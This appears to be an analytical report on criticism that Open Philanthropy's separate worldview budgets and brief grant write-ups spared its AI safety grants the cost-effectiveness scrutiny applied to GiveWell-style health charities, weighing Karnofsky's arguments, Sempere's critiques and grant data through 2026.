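# Did separate worldview budgets exempt AI grants from scrutiny? The criticism of Open Philanthropy and the replies

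## The funder, its separate budgets and the criticism

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, researches causes and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grants have paid for malaria nets, campaigns against caging hens, housing reform in American cities and, since 2015, work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy decides how much each broad kind of giving should get, then looks for the best grants within that share, rather than ranking all grants on a single scale. Critics say this let its AI grants avoid the tests that health charities had to pass. Defenders answer that those tests suit some kinds of giving better than others, and that AI grants faced tests of their own.

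### Where the money comes from and where it goes

GiveWell, the older organisation, is a charity evaluator. It looks for programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, publishes its reasoning and directs donors' money to them. In 2011 it began a joint project with Good Ventures. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna explained the choice by saying that she and Moskovitz did not hire their own foundation staff and that they intended the project's research to serve other donors too. Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the aim was to apply GiveWell's concern with cost-effectiveness to areas with less evidence and higher risk.

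The project became an independent organisation in June 2017, but it remains close to GiveWell. According to a page that GiveWell (2017) has kept up to date, Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's. The criticism gets much of its force from this shared history, because critics are holding Open Philanthropy to a standard that GiveWell, its founding partner, made well known.

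Good Ventures is still the main funder, but its share has fallen. Other donors accounted for about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied more than $200 million of a total above $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion forecast for 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). Spending in August 2026 alone was $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These sums cover technical safety research (making AI systems behave as intended), security, and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). AI policy is not listed, so total spending on AI may be higher.

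Funding for global health has also surged. Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024. The plan for 2026 was $175 million until July, when Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced $1 billion instead. That will nearly double the total the funder had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade, and Coefficient Giving describes it as a one-off. The funder also makes other health grants, including for vaccine research and campaigns against lead poisoning, so comparing the two billions leaves out some of its health spending. The comparison still shows that AI is no longer a minor part of the funder's work. The grants that critics have examined are mostly older and smaller. The best known, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, is less than a fifth of the $160 million that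 Coefficient Giving recently approved for Resolution, a new organisation for research on AI alignment.

### How GiveWell reaches a cost per life saved

Malaria nets are the standard example. GiveWell starts from a pooled analysis, by the medical research network Cochrane, of 23 randomised controlled trials, and summarises all 23 in a public spreadsheet. It then applies the result to the places where the nets will go. In *Against Malaria Foundation*, its write-up of a December 2024 grant for nets in four African countries, GiveWell estimates that full and effective coverage cuts malaria deaths among children under five by 68%. It then adjusts for deaths that malaria causes indirectly, for nets that people already have, and for drugs and vaccines that protect some of the same children.

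The last step is cost. GiveWell expected a $7.2 million grant from 2020 to provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, or roughly one life for every 940 nets. For the nets that went to Guinea, it estimated a cost of $4,500 per life saved. A reader who finds any step too generous can open the model, enter a lower number and see how the result changes.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, has the latest figures. They are averages for grants made in 2022 to 2024 and range from $3,500 to $5,500.

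| Programme | Approximate unit cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination (northern Nigeria) | $146 per infant | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

GiveWell compares programmes that do different kinds of good by measuring each against the good a dollar does when given as cash to someone living on $2.15 a day. By May 2026, a programme had to look at least six times as good as that to get funding, down from eight times in 2025. GiveWell calls this threshold its "bar". Comparing an averted death with a rise in income requires a moral judgement that trials can't provide, and GiveWell calls its own numbers "extremely rough".

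The nets are GiveWell's best-documented work, so a critic who uses them as the standard is not describing how GiveWell handles all its money. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* shows that 71% of the funds it directed that year went to programmes outside the four in the table, and GiveWell made some smaller grants with no formal estimate.

Coefficient Giving applies a similar bar to its own grants in global health and wellbeing. Since July 2026, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or must buy a year of healthy life for every $100. Before that the bar was twice as high. Work without trials behind it must also clear the bar. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives the example of a team developing a cheap scanner for lead in paint. The scanner does good only if regulators validate it and national authorities adopt it and then get lead out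 of the paint on sale. Staff estimate the probability of each step, multiply the probabilities, and arrive at 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, more than three times what even the old bar required. Each probability is a judgement, so such an estimate is much weaker than one that starts from 23 trials, but the funder thinks it worth making.

Coefficient Giving takes a different approach to catastrophic risks, including those from AI. For goals such as reducing the chance of a bioterrorist disaster, it finds formal estimates for single grants "less illuminating" (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For these grants, its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. The funder acknowledges this difference in method, but critics dispute whether it was justified and what else accompanied it.

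### Worldviews, budgets and hits

The funder explains this difference using terms that date from 2016. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. For example, the best use of money could be a charity with strong evidence that serves the world's poorest people under one worldview, and reducing the risk of global catastrophe under another. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, values, or how to reason when the facts are poor, and it is often hard to tell which. A grant is "longtermist" if the case for it depends mainly on the long-run future, for instance on making human extinction less likely.

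Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible, instead of backing only the one that looks best. Open Philanthropy adopted it because it saw no agreed unit for comparing different kinds of good, and because it expected each cause to run short of excellent grants as the money grew. The idea doesn't determine how large each share should be. In 2016 Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy had no detailed framework for deciding this, and Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current version of the page, still says there is no precise formula. It lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that gives weight to animals.

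A worldview budget, which Open Philanthropy called a "bucket", is the share of money set aside for the causes that one worldview favours. According to Berger in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, staff try to use shared units and get the most from each dollar within an area, but the split between areas depends on how much weight the funder puts on each worldview. An AI grant therefore competes with other grants against catastrophic risk. It is compared with malaria nets only indirectly, at the earlier stage when the funder decides how big each budget should be.

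Hits-based giving is a separate idea, though it often comes up in the same arguments. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains it with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder that cares only about the expected total should be equally willing to make either grant. Over many grants like the second, it accepts a lot of failures because it expects a few large successes to make up for them.

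A funder can give this way and still put a number on every grant, as the paint scanner shows, but it is hard to judge the results afterwards. If most grants are expected to fail, even five failures are weak evidence of bad judgement. Karnofsky acknowledged this problem in 2016. He named AI risk as a cause in which the money would more likely than not have no impact, and he granted that if a funder put all its resources into long shots, neither it nor outsiders could easily assess its record. He offered worldview diversification as a partial remedy, since ten very different long shots ought to produce one or two successes. That would help someone judge the funder as a whole, but it would help much less in judging the AI grants in particular.

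### The five claims

The criticism comes from a number of people, and few of them make all of it. It separates into five claims.

1. *Separate budgets removed the comparison with global health.* An AI grant had to look good beside other grants in its own budget. Nobody had to show that it would do more good than the same money spent on nets.
2. *AI grants carried no published estimates.* Outsiders could read a description of a grant and the reasons for it, but they had no figure for the good expected per dollar and so nothing to take apart as they could take apart GiveWell's model.
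3. *Estimates were possible.* Anyone who thinks a grant against AI risk worthwhile must have some idea of how large the risk is and how far the grant might reduce it. Those ideas can go into a spreadsheet, however rough.
4. *The judges were too close to the grantees.* The people who assessed AI grants belonged to the same small circle as the people who received them, and some had personal or financial ties to them. The OpenAI grant is the usual example.
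5. *Nobody outside could check results or impose consequences.* Once the money had gone, outsiders had little means of finding out whether a grant had worked, and no means of making the funder pay for a mistake.

These claims are independent, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Even if Open Philanthropy published no estimates for its AI grants, that counts against it only if it could have produced estimates that weren't too arbitrary to be useful. This is why it matters to keep the second claim apart from the third. Closeness to grantees is a different problem. A disinterested panel could approve AI grants for years without asking whether bed nets would have been a better use of the money. And an estimate by a grantee's friend could be biased even if it were published, though strangers could at least check the arithmetic.

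Part of the last claim applies to nearly all private philanthropy. No outsider can take away Good Ventures' control of its money because of a bad malaria grant, either. Coefficient Giving considers this freedom an advantage because it lets philanthropists back unproven ideas that governments would have to justify to voters and companies to shareholders. If AI grants are a special case, the more likely reason is that their results are harder to check. An outsider can count bed nets and ask whether families sleep under them, but it is much less obvious what to count when a grant was meant to make a catastrophe less likely.

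This report also distinguishes scrutiny from accountability, two words that people in this debate often use interchangeably. Scrutiny is the examination of a grant before the money goes out, including who looked at it, what they compared it with and whether they wrote down a number. Accountability means having to answer for the grant afterwards, which requires that somebody finds out what happened and that the findings have consequences. The first four claims are mainly about scrutiny and the fifth is about accountability. A grant can easily have one without the other. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation, which limits how much scrutiny the grant can have had but doesn't show whether anyone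 will have to answer for the $10 million in five years' time.

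## What a separate budget exempts a grant from

Critics are right that AI grants did not have to compete with malaria nets. Open Philanthropy announced this in January 2018. How much it matters depends on why Open Philanthropy chose this arrangement and whether it exempted AI grants from any scrutiny besides comparison with nets.

### The argument for spreading the money

Comparing grants for people with grants for chickens shows most clearly why Open Philanthropy has difficulty with a common measure. In 2016 Karnofsky compared GiveWell's figure for nets, about $100 for a year of human life, with a rough figure for campaigns against battery cages, about one cent for the equivalent of a year of a hen's life. For someone who values the two years equally, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. For someone who values the human year 100 times as highly, they still do 100 times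 as much good, and for someone who thinks hens don't matter, they do none. The two would come out roughly even only by coincidence, so a funder that uses one measure for everything will probably end up giving all its money to one cause.

Karnofsky argued that spreading the money can still do more good in total if the funder is very unsure which worldview is best and each cause offers diminishing returns. He guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good in causes like AI risk and farm animal welfare. In a footnote, he supposed that there are ten worldviews, and that a certain sum does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Giving that sum to each of the ten yields 5 + 9 = 14 units. Giving all the money to the best one yields only 10, because ten times the money does twice the good.

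The case for spreading money across worldviews is stronger when the funder may be mistaken about their value. In a second version of the example, one worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. A funder that spreads its money is sure to fund the worldview worth 1,000 and gets at least 1,008 units in total. A funder that concentrates on one worldview has a one in ten chance of 1,000 units, a one in ten chance of nothing and an eight in ten chance of 5. That averages 104 units, or 208 once doubled, because spending ten times as much on a worldview doubles what it yields.

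Karnofsky also said that the argument works only if the worldviews have reasonably similar expected value, and that it probably fails if one is better by orders of magnitude. In the footnote's example, spreading and concentrating both yield 18 units if the best worldview is nine times as good as each of the others. If it is 100 times as good, spreading yields 109 and concentrating yields 200.

Equal shares aren't the best split by this arithmetic either, and Karnofsky never said they were. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good done, it also cuts the value of an extra dollar to a fifth. In the original example, the ideal split then gives the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, a little over half the total, and yields nearly 16 units. Under the same rule, a worldview 100 times as good as the rest would get about 99% of the money. So a funder that relies on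 this argument still has to estimate how good its AI grants are compared with its health grants, but it can do so once, when it sets the budgets, instead of every time it makes a grant.

Such an estimate also goes out of date. In 2016 Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk over the following decade or so, and that returns would fall steeply above that amount. Coefficient Giving now expects to spend more than $1 billion on AI in one year. His judgement may have been right at the time, since the field has grown enormously, but it can't justify the present budget.

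Another of his arguments doesn't need a common scale. In it, people with different values agree, before they know who will be rich, that whoever gets a fortune will put some of it into each person's favourite cause. When returns diminish this fast, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved by their own values, and the others gain far more. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share the winnings.

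### Whether nets and AI grants share a unit

Coefficient Giving now defends dividing its money between worldviews mainly by arguing that some moral views have no shared scale. It concedes that this philosophical claim is controversial, and it accepts that dividing the money this way will not maximise impact by any single standard.

*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) explains the technical basis for the claim with an example about chickens. Suppose there is an even chance that a chicken counts for 1% of a human and an even chance that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and most of the money goes to chickens because they are so cheap to help. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and the money goes to humans.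 Both calculations use the same probabilities, but the choice of unit changes the answer.

This is a good reason to distrust a single scale for hens and people, but a weaker reason to refuse to compare malaria nets with AI safety, since both of those may save people who are alive today. Karnofsky accepted in 2018 that a large enough cut in catastrophic risk could be worth paying for because of its benefits to the current generation alone. Nets and AI safety could then both be measured in lives saved, and the remaining obstacle would be that nobody knows the probabilities well.

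He answered that many people favour near-term giving because they distrust speculative calculations. Using such a calculation to settle their dispute with longtermists would assume what they deny. This argument is fair to the sceptics, but it is a weaker defence of a funder that has already decided to back speculative work.

AI grants might also have won an open contest, as Karnofsky expected. He thought that a single measure would probably lead Open Philanthropy to put nearly everything into longtermist work. He saw a more than 10% chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as much as a count of lives saved today implies. On a common scale, a 10% chance of that multiplier gives an expected multiplier of 100 billion, which no malaria programme can match.

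The budgets he proposed were less lopsided. He expected to recommend at least half of the money for longtermist causes and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. So by his reckoning, the separate budgets kept funding for bed nets from being diverted to AI.

Comparing an AI grant with a malaria programme on those terms would have been a poor test of the grant anyway. If preventing extinction carries a weight of 100 billion, almost any grant that reduces the risk at all will beat a malaria programme, even if the grant is badly run. It would be more useful to count only people alive now, or to estimate how much risk the grant was likely to remove.

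Karnofsky wanted the 10% to show a plain commitment to helping people in need. He also thought that, without it, other board members would be "far more nervous about the possibility and consequences of self-deception", given how ambitious much of the funder's work had become. These reasons had little to do with cost-effectiveness. Worrying about self-deception is reasonable, but paying for bed nets does nothing to detect it in an AI programme.

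### The other tests a grant can face

Staff can test a grant in several ways besides comparing it with other causes. They can compare it with other grants in the same cause, estimate its value for their own use, publish the estimate, or ask people with no stake in the grant to review it.

A separate budget exempts a grant only from comparison with other causes. AI grants and grants for malaria nets had separate budgets, so neither had to beat the other. GiveWell nevertheless kept publishing its trials, models and cost per life saved for nets. If AI grants got less scrutiny than nets, the separate budget can't be the whole explanation.

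Some budgets have a strict common measure for their grants, such as the bar for global health and wellbeing. If one area in that budget runs short of grants that clear the bar while another has too many to fund, Coefficient Giving can move money from the first to the second until the last dollar does about the same good in each.

The exemption could still have widened in another way. Good Ventures told its readers that under the 2018 plan, each budget would have its own standards and its own way of assessing grants. The global health worldview prioritizes evidence and measurable gains, so its standards would naturally include estimates. Staff working on catastrophic risk could choose standards that didn't, though nothing in the plan required them to accept weaker tests.

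### The order of events

If the budgets caused the lack of scrutiny, they ought to have come first. Mostly they didn't.

| Date | What Open Philanthropy did |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Stopped publishing detailed write-ups of grants by default |
| December 2016 | Explained worldview diversification and said that it roughly compared grants with cash transfers |
| March 2017 | Made the $30 million grant to OpenAI |
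| January 2018 | Set out the plan for separate budgets and dropped the single benchmark |
| November 2022 | Paused most new longtermist commitments |
| Early 2023 | Announced a higher bar, based on a ranking of past grants |

The December 2016 post is the best guide to the rules at the time of the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky wrote that staff had tried to benchmark grants roughly against giving cash directly to poor people. Where they couldn't, they often asked whether a grant would substantially strengthen the community of people and organisations working on the cause. A grant also had to look reasonably likely to compete with grants in other causes. So Open Philanthropy did compare grants across causes in March 2017, but the comparison was loose and relied heavily on intuition.

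Open Philanthropy would fund "reasonably strong" opportunities in causes that seemed particularly promising or neglected, but elsewhere it tended to look for "very strong" ones. Karnofsky did not say which causes got the lower bar. AI risk is an obvious candidate, since few other funders supported it. If it did get the lower bar, AI grants had an advantage before they had a separate budget.

Karnofsky also noted in the same post that Open Philanthropy could afford every grant that met its standards. Competition within a budget only works as a test if some acceptable grants go unfunded, and in 2016 none had to. The abundance of money may explain more about the early AI grants than any theory of worldviews does.

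Despite the dates, separate budgets could still have had some effect. Open Philanthropy was already choosing causes and hiring specialists to run them before it wrote the 2018 plan, so some of the separation is older than the formal policy. The plan could also have prolonged a gap that already existed. But it can't have caused the change in publication policy or the grant to OpenAI. Anyone who blames the budgets for those must mean the earlier, informal habit of backing several causes at once, and under that habit staff still made a rough comparison with cash transfers.

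### When the money ran short

Longtermist grants competed with one another most visibly in 2022 and 2023. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 eliminated a group of funders who had supported similar work. A fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had also reduced the wealth behind Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI, while it decided how much to raise its bar for funding.

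Staff then ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by the FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They used rough numerical estimates and intuition, and sometimes ranked the first million dollars of a grant separately from the next million. They also calculated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. Then they sorted the grants into tiers and set a cutoff.

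Open Philanthropy would now fund everything in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money from those 18 months had gone to grants in the top four tiers, and another 30% to the fifth. Open Philanthropy's best guess was that 55% of its recent longtermist spending would have met the new bar.

The other 45% weren't necessarily mistakes, because other funders had disappeared and the number of good applicants had grown, so the same grant now faced stiffer competition. But the exercise shows that AI grants were compared with each other within their own budget, and that private estimates of some kind existed. It also suggests that Open Philanthropy ranked the grants strictly only when money was tight, nearly five years after the 2018 plan.

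Outsiders could make little use of the resulting longtermist bar, which meant "at least as good as certain grants near the line", because only people who knew those grants could apply it. By contrast, anyone can check a programme against the bar that GiveWell publishes. Some readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list, and several grantees, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, were willing to have their own tiers made public. Other readers feared that people would misread a hasty ranking, or that publishing it would damage relations with grantees. The decision about publication had nothing to do with separate budgets, since Open Philanthropy could have published the tiers and kept the budgets as they were.

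### Do separate budgets weaken the other tests?

Separate budgets could plausibly exempt AI grants from scrutiny. A funder that holds every grant to the same bar needs at least a rough estimate of each grant's value, because it has no other way to compare an AI lab with a vaccine trial. Once the AI team has its own budget, nobody outside the team needs that estimate.

Karnofsky came close to saying this in 2018. He explained that Open Philanthropy liked to give each cause a fairly stable budget from year to year, partly because staff then did not have to estimate the cost-effectiveness of every grant and compare it with the options in all other causes. He said such comparisons would be slow because the specialist who knows the grant would have to combine that knowledge with what other people know about the other causes. He also expected it to be easier to estimate the value of the last dollar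 within one budget than across all of them.

Criminal justice reform shows how comparison with other causes can affect a programme that isn't exempt from it. Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021. The programme was part of the global health and wellbeing side, so in principle it faced the same bar as GiveWell's charities. Its head said in a 2020 interview, with many caveats, that the work scored about 250 on the funder's scale and GiveWell's scored about 1,000. In 2021 Open Philanthropy moved the programme into a new organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million in initial funding.

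Sempere (2022), in *A critical review of Open Philanthropy’s bet on criminal justice reform*, argued that this took far too long. He estimated that broad reform would cost between $1,300 and $290,000 per year of healthy life, against $90 to $800 for malaria nets. The ranges are wide but don't overlap. By his account, Open Philanthropy gave out about half of the $200 million after its own figures had placed the cause below its other options. Open Philanthropy replied, among other things, that Just Impact could raise money from other donors, which would make the starting grant worth more than it looked.

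So a weak programme still received a great deal of money under a common bar, but the bar gave the funder a reason to leave and Sempere a basis for complaint. No published scale would have ranked an AI programme that did equally badly below malaria nets.

Sempere also comes closer than other critics of the budgets to blaming them for weak scrutiny. He suspected that worldview diversification had begun as an approximation to maximising expected value and had turned into something like a peace pact between causes, which discouraged people from comparing them. But he was writing about criminal justice, and the scrutiny he found missing was comparison between causes. He did not argue that the budgets had kept AI estimates unpublished or put grantees' friends in charge of decisions, so extending his point to AI grants is an inference.

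The inference that a separate budget exempts a grant from scrutiny is reasonable for private estimates, because Karnofsky's remark about stable budgets directly supports it. It is weaker for published estimates, because Open Philanthropy had already cut back its write-ups before it planned the budgets. It doesn't extend to conflicts of interest.

### Proposals to change the budgets

Most critics of separate budgets want something other than tougher tests for AI grants. One early critic, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, thought a large donor should fund only one cause or a few. Open Philanthropy expected one of its criminal justice grants to avert a year in prison for every $29. He compared that grant with campaigns that spared hens between 38 and 250 years in a cage for each dollar. To prefer the prison grant, a donor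 would have to think a year in prison for a person is at least 1,100 times as bad as a year in a cage for a hen. He argued that no plausible fall in returns could close that gap.

Following his advice would have sent more money to AI. He ranked AI safety and pandemic preparedness among the best causes, and American policy reform among those to drop. One reply was that Open Philanthropy wanted to remain able to switch causes when a better one appeared, and that specializing in AI or animals would make this harder by tying its staff, reputation and contacts to that cause.

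Another objection is that fixed budgets can be wasteful. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, showed that they can make a funder's choices contradict one another. Suppose a funder has separate budgets for health and safety. In the first year, it makes a grant worth 3 units of safety and turns down one of the same size worth 5 units of health, which implies that it values a unit of safety more than a unit of health. The next year, the health grants available are worse and the safety grants are better, but the budgets stay the same. The funder makes a grant worth 2 units of health and turns down one worth 4 units of safety, which implies that it now values a unit of health more. If it had made the health grant in the first year and the safety grant in the second, it would have ended up with 3 more units of health and 1 more of safety.

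Sempere suggested allowing trades between worldviews. He thought it would be better for the funder to estimate how much it values each kind of good and divide its money so that the last dollar spent in each area is equally valuable. Karnofsky, at Open Philanthropy, had already imagined a trade in 2018, in which the longtermist budget would grow if the risk of civilisational collapse rose above an agreed level and shrink if it fell below another.

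One commenter on Sempere's essay replied that any fixed yearly budget has this flaw, even with only one worldview, and that letting each budget save and borrow would fix it. Lending between worldviews is riskier than this. If the people worried about AI grow more alarmed every year, they will keep borrowing from the farm animal welfare budget and promising to repay once they are less worried, which may never happen. Separate budgets exist partly to keep the other causes funded if the AI worldview turns out to be badly wrong.

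I don't think a funder that takes its own fallibility seriously can easily dismiss that reply. But it only supports limiting how much AI work receives, and doesn't justify leaving the grants within that limit unexamined. Sempere's preferred remedy was to equalise values across causes, but nobody could yet do this in the way he wanted because estimates for speculative longtermist work were, as he acknowledged, still very rudimentary.

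A philosopher who supports worldview diversification would keep the budgets but redraw the lines between them. He argued that the current division seems to depend on whether animals count and whether future people count, and he found neither question especially uncertain. He proposed one budget for reducing suffering, one for reliably building up humanity's capacities, and one for long shots with enormous potential. Global health would belong to the second, because healthy people go on to do other good things, and AI safety would belong to the third.

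Critics replied that this scheme would change global health giving more than he supposed. A funder that cared mainly about building capacity might favour people likely to contribute most later, and so neglect the very poorest. Many donors also save lives because they think lives matter in themselves, whatever the survivors go on to achieve.

The effect would be different for AI grants. Under the philosopher's scheme, the choice between long shots and global health depends mainly on how far one trusts explicit estimates of expected value, and those who trust them most should favour long shots. It would therefore be odd to make grants without such estimates from a budget based on confidence in them.

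## What was published about AI grants

Critics are largely right that outsiders saw no estimate of how much good an AI grant would do. Open Philanthropy explained even some very large AI grants in two or three sentences, without such a figure. But it wrote just as briefly about most of its other large grants, and it had ended its practice of writing about every grant in detail six months before it gave OpenAI any money. The published information on malaria nets looks so different mainly because GiveWell publishes its own analysis of them.

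### The change of policy in 2016

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth write-up of most grants. On a page about that policy, it said it found it valuable to explain its thinking, including its hopes for a grant and its reservations. It allowed occasional exceptions to save staff time or because a grantee was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy wanted to publish. Open Philanthropy promised to give its reasons, but not a cost-effectiveness estimate, so returning to the policy would give outsiders more reasoning to dispute but not necessarily an estimate.

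Karnofsky announced the change in a blog post for Open Philanthropy. He thought he and his colleagues had confused sharing what they were learning with explaining nearly every decision so fully that anyone could follow and criticise it. Such full explanation suited GiveWell, which exists to make recommendations to the public, but Open Philanthropy existed to give money away well and to share findings that others could build on. It began to say "openness" instead of "transparency", because "transparency" suggested completeness.

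AI was his main example of why full explanations had come to take too much time. Earlier that year he had written two blog posts on why the risks of advanced AI were an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. They took more than 70 hours of his time, plus time from many other people, and still gave only a broad outline. The full case depended on long conversations with experts in several fields. GiveWell looks for programmes whose merits it can demonstrate with public, checkable information. Open Philanthropy had dropped that condition so that it could consider riskier grants, and as a result it often couldn't make its full case to strangers.

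That trade-off was real, because requiring every grant to have a case as easy to check as the one for nets would have ruled out most work on AI risk in 2016, both good and bad. But the 70 hours went into explaining a whole cause, which a funder has to do only once. A page about a single grant would take much less time, because it can assume the cause is worth funding and explain only why this group should get this much money.

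Karnofsky also said that the public's reactions had seldom been helpful, because general readers couldn't see the whole argument. For criticism, staff relied on the communities that knew each issue best. But if a funder publishes less, general readers' criticism will be less useful, and the funder will see even less reason to publish. Relying on experts also makes it more important that they are independent of the grantees.

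His next reason was controversy. Details of a policy grant can help the grantee's opponents anticipate its plans, and some opponents might harass staff. Readers might also misunderstand Open Philanthropy. On AI, it expected some people to think it alarmist and hostile to technology, and others to think it overconfident and obsessed with technology. It believed it had mostly managed these risks so far, but only by taking great care over what it said. If its reputation suffered, it could lose recruits and partners, and the experts it relied on might become less willing to give feedback.

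The last reason was administrative. Programme officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant to their colleagues and explained it to the public. Under the new system they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff prepared anything for publication. This saved the officers time, but it made each public write-up an extra job that no longer helped anyone inside the organisation.

Staff now recorded their reasoning in documents that outsiders didn't see, so a short public page is poor evidence that they thought little about a grant. The funder's AI staff still write such documents. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for a fellowship with the technical AI safety team, lists grant investigations and write-ups among the tasks a fellow might do. But outsiders can't check whether the internal write-ups are any good.

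Open Philanthropy still published a good deal about its grants. It planned to keep listing the date, amount and recipient of nearly every grant, with a link to a page explaining the wider cause. It would temporarily withhold even those facts if they were sensitive, but expected to do so rarely. It also promised annual reviews, posts about important changes of mind, and detailed write-ups of grants that were interesting or especially representative of its strategy. The OpenAI grant still got a detailed page. GiveWell is an unusually demanding standard for comparison, and Karnofsky may well have been right that Open Philanthropy shared far more than other funders.

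### How short the write-ups became

Vasco Grilo, who writes often on the Effective Altruism Forum, later measured the length of Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants …*, took the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas, as listed on 17 February 2024, and counted the paragraphs on its page. He left out headings and standard lines, such as those naming the grant's investigator or mentioning earlier support, and counted a bulleted list as one paragraph. The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars, and the write-ups averaged 2.5 paragraphs. Of the 30 write-ups, 23 had just one paragraph.

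By that calculation, the other seven averaged more than seven paragraphs each, so some grants still got detailed write-ups, though as exceptions. But these were the largest grants in their areas, and a funder explaining only some of its grants might be expected to start with those.

The count is limited as evidence about AI. It covered one grant for each area, so it included very few AI grants. It also measured length, which doesn't show whether a write-up contained an estimate. Grilo left out standard lines, including those directing readers to another organisation's page for more details, so a grant with one paragraph on Open Philanthropy's site might have had a long public analysis elsewhere.

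The count does show that short write-ups were normal across the whole organisation. Open Philanthropy grouped its work into 17 broad areas, of which nine belonged to global health and wellbeing and only four to global catastrophic risks. Its grant listings gave two sentences to a trial of handing out mosquito nets through schools in Côte d'Ivoire, which cost nearly $3 million, and one sentence to a $400,000 grant related to AI governance. They were equally brief about a $650,000 grant to a group that helps egg producers find out the sex of chicks before they hatch, so that producers needn't kill the males. Open Philanthropy wrote little about the mosquito net trial too, so the short write-ups of AI grants don't seem to be a sign that those grants were weak.

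The same policy had unequal effects, though, because much of the global health money went to charities that GiveWell had already analysed in public. The largest grant the funder has ever announced, made recently, is $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving is providing $212 million, and GiveWell, which researched and recommended the grant, is paying the rest. Coefficient Giving could describe such a grant in one sentence, and a sceptical reader could still consult GiveWell's public model of what nets achieve. AI grants have no equivalent of GiveWell, so when Coefficient Giving describes one in a single sentence, the reader may have little else to go on.

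For years this advantage covered only a small part of the funder's giving. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving originally expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10% of its 2026 grants. The July increase to $1 billion changed that, and it no longer looks like a one-off. On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over the two years. Including the money for 2026, the total is $4.5 billion over three years. As this money goes out, outsiders will be able to examine far more of the funder's health giving than of its AI giving, even if the funder writes equally short pages about both.

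### The large AI grants of 2025 and 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving AI safety funding, counted 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million. It could not say how much more went to non-public ones.

A reader might learn little from several years of grant pages about Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million in four grants and described it as a new institution working on AI alignment to reduce catastrophic risks. The page named the grant's investigator, but someone else wrote it, as the 2016 system intended, and Redwood's staff reviewed it before publication. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $10.7 million and explained the grant in two sentences. One gave the amount, the period and the purpose (general support),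 and the other described Redwood as a non-profit focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests. A final line noted the earlier support and the focus area. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave another $5.3 million and used the same description.

None of these pages has an estimate, and the later ones don't describe what Redwood had done with the earlier money. A short 2025 notice from Good Ventures of $1.1 million for Redwood to work with outside researchers has no estimate either. Together, the four pages account for $26.5 million.

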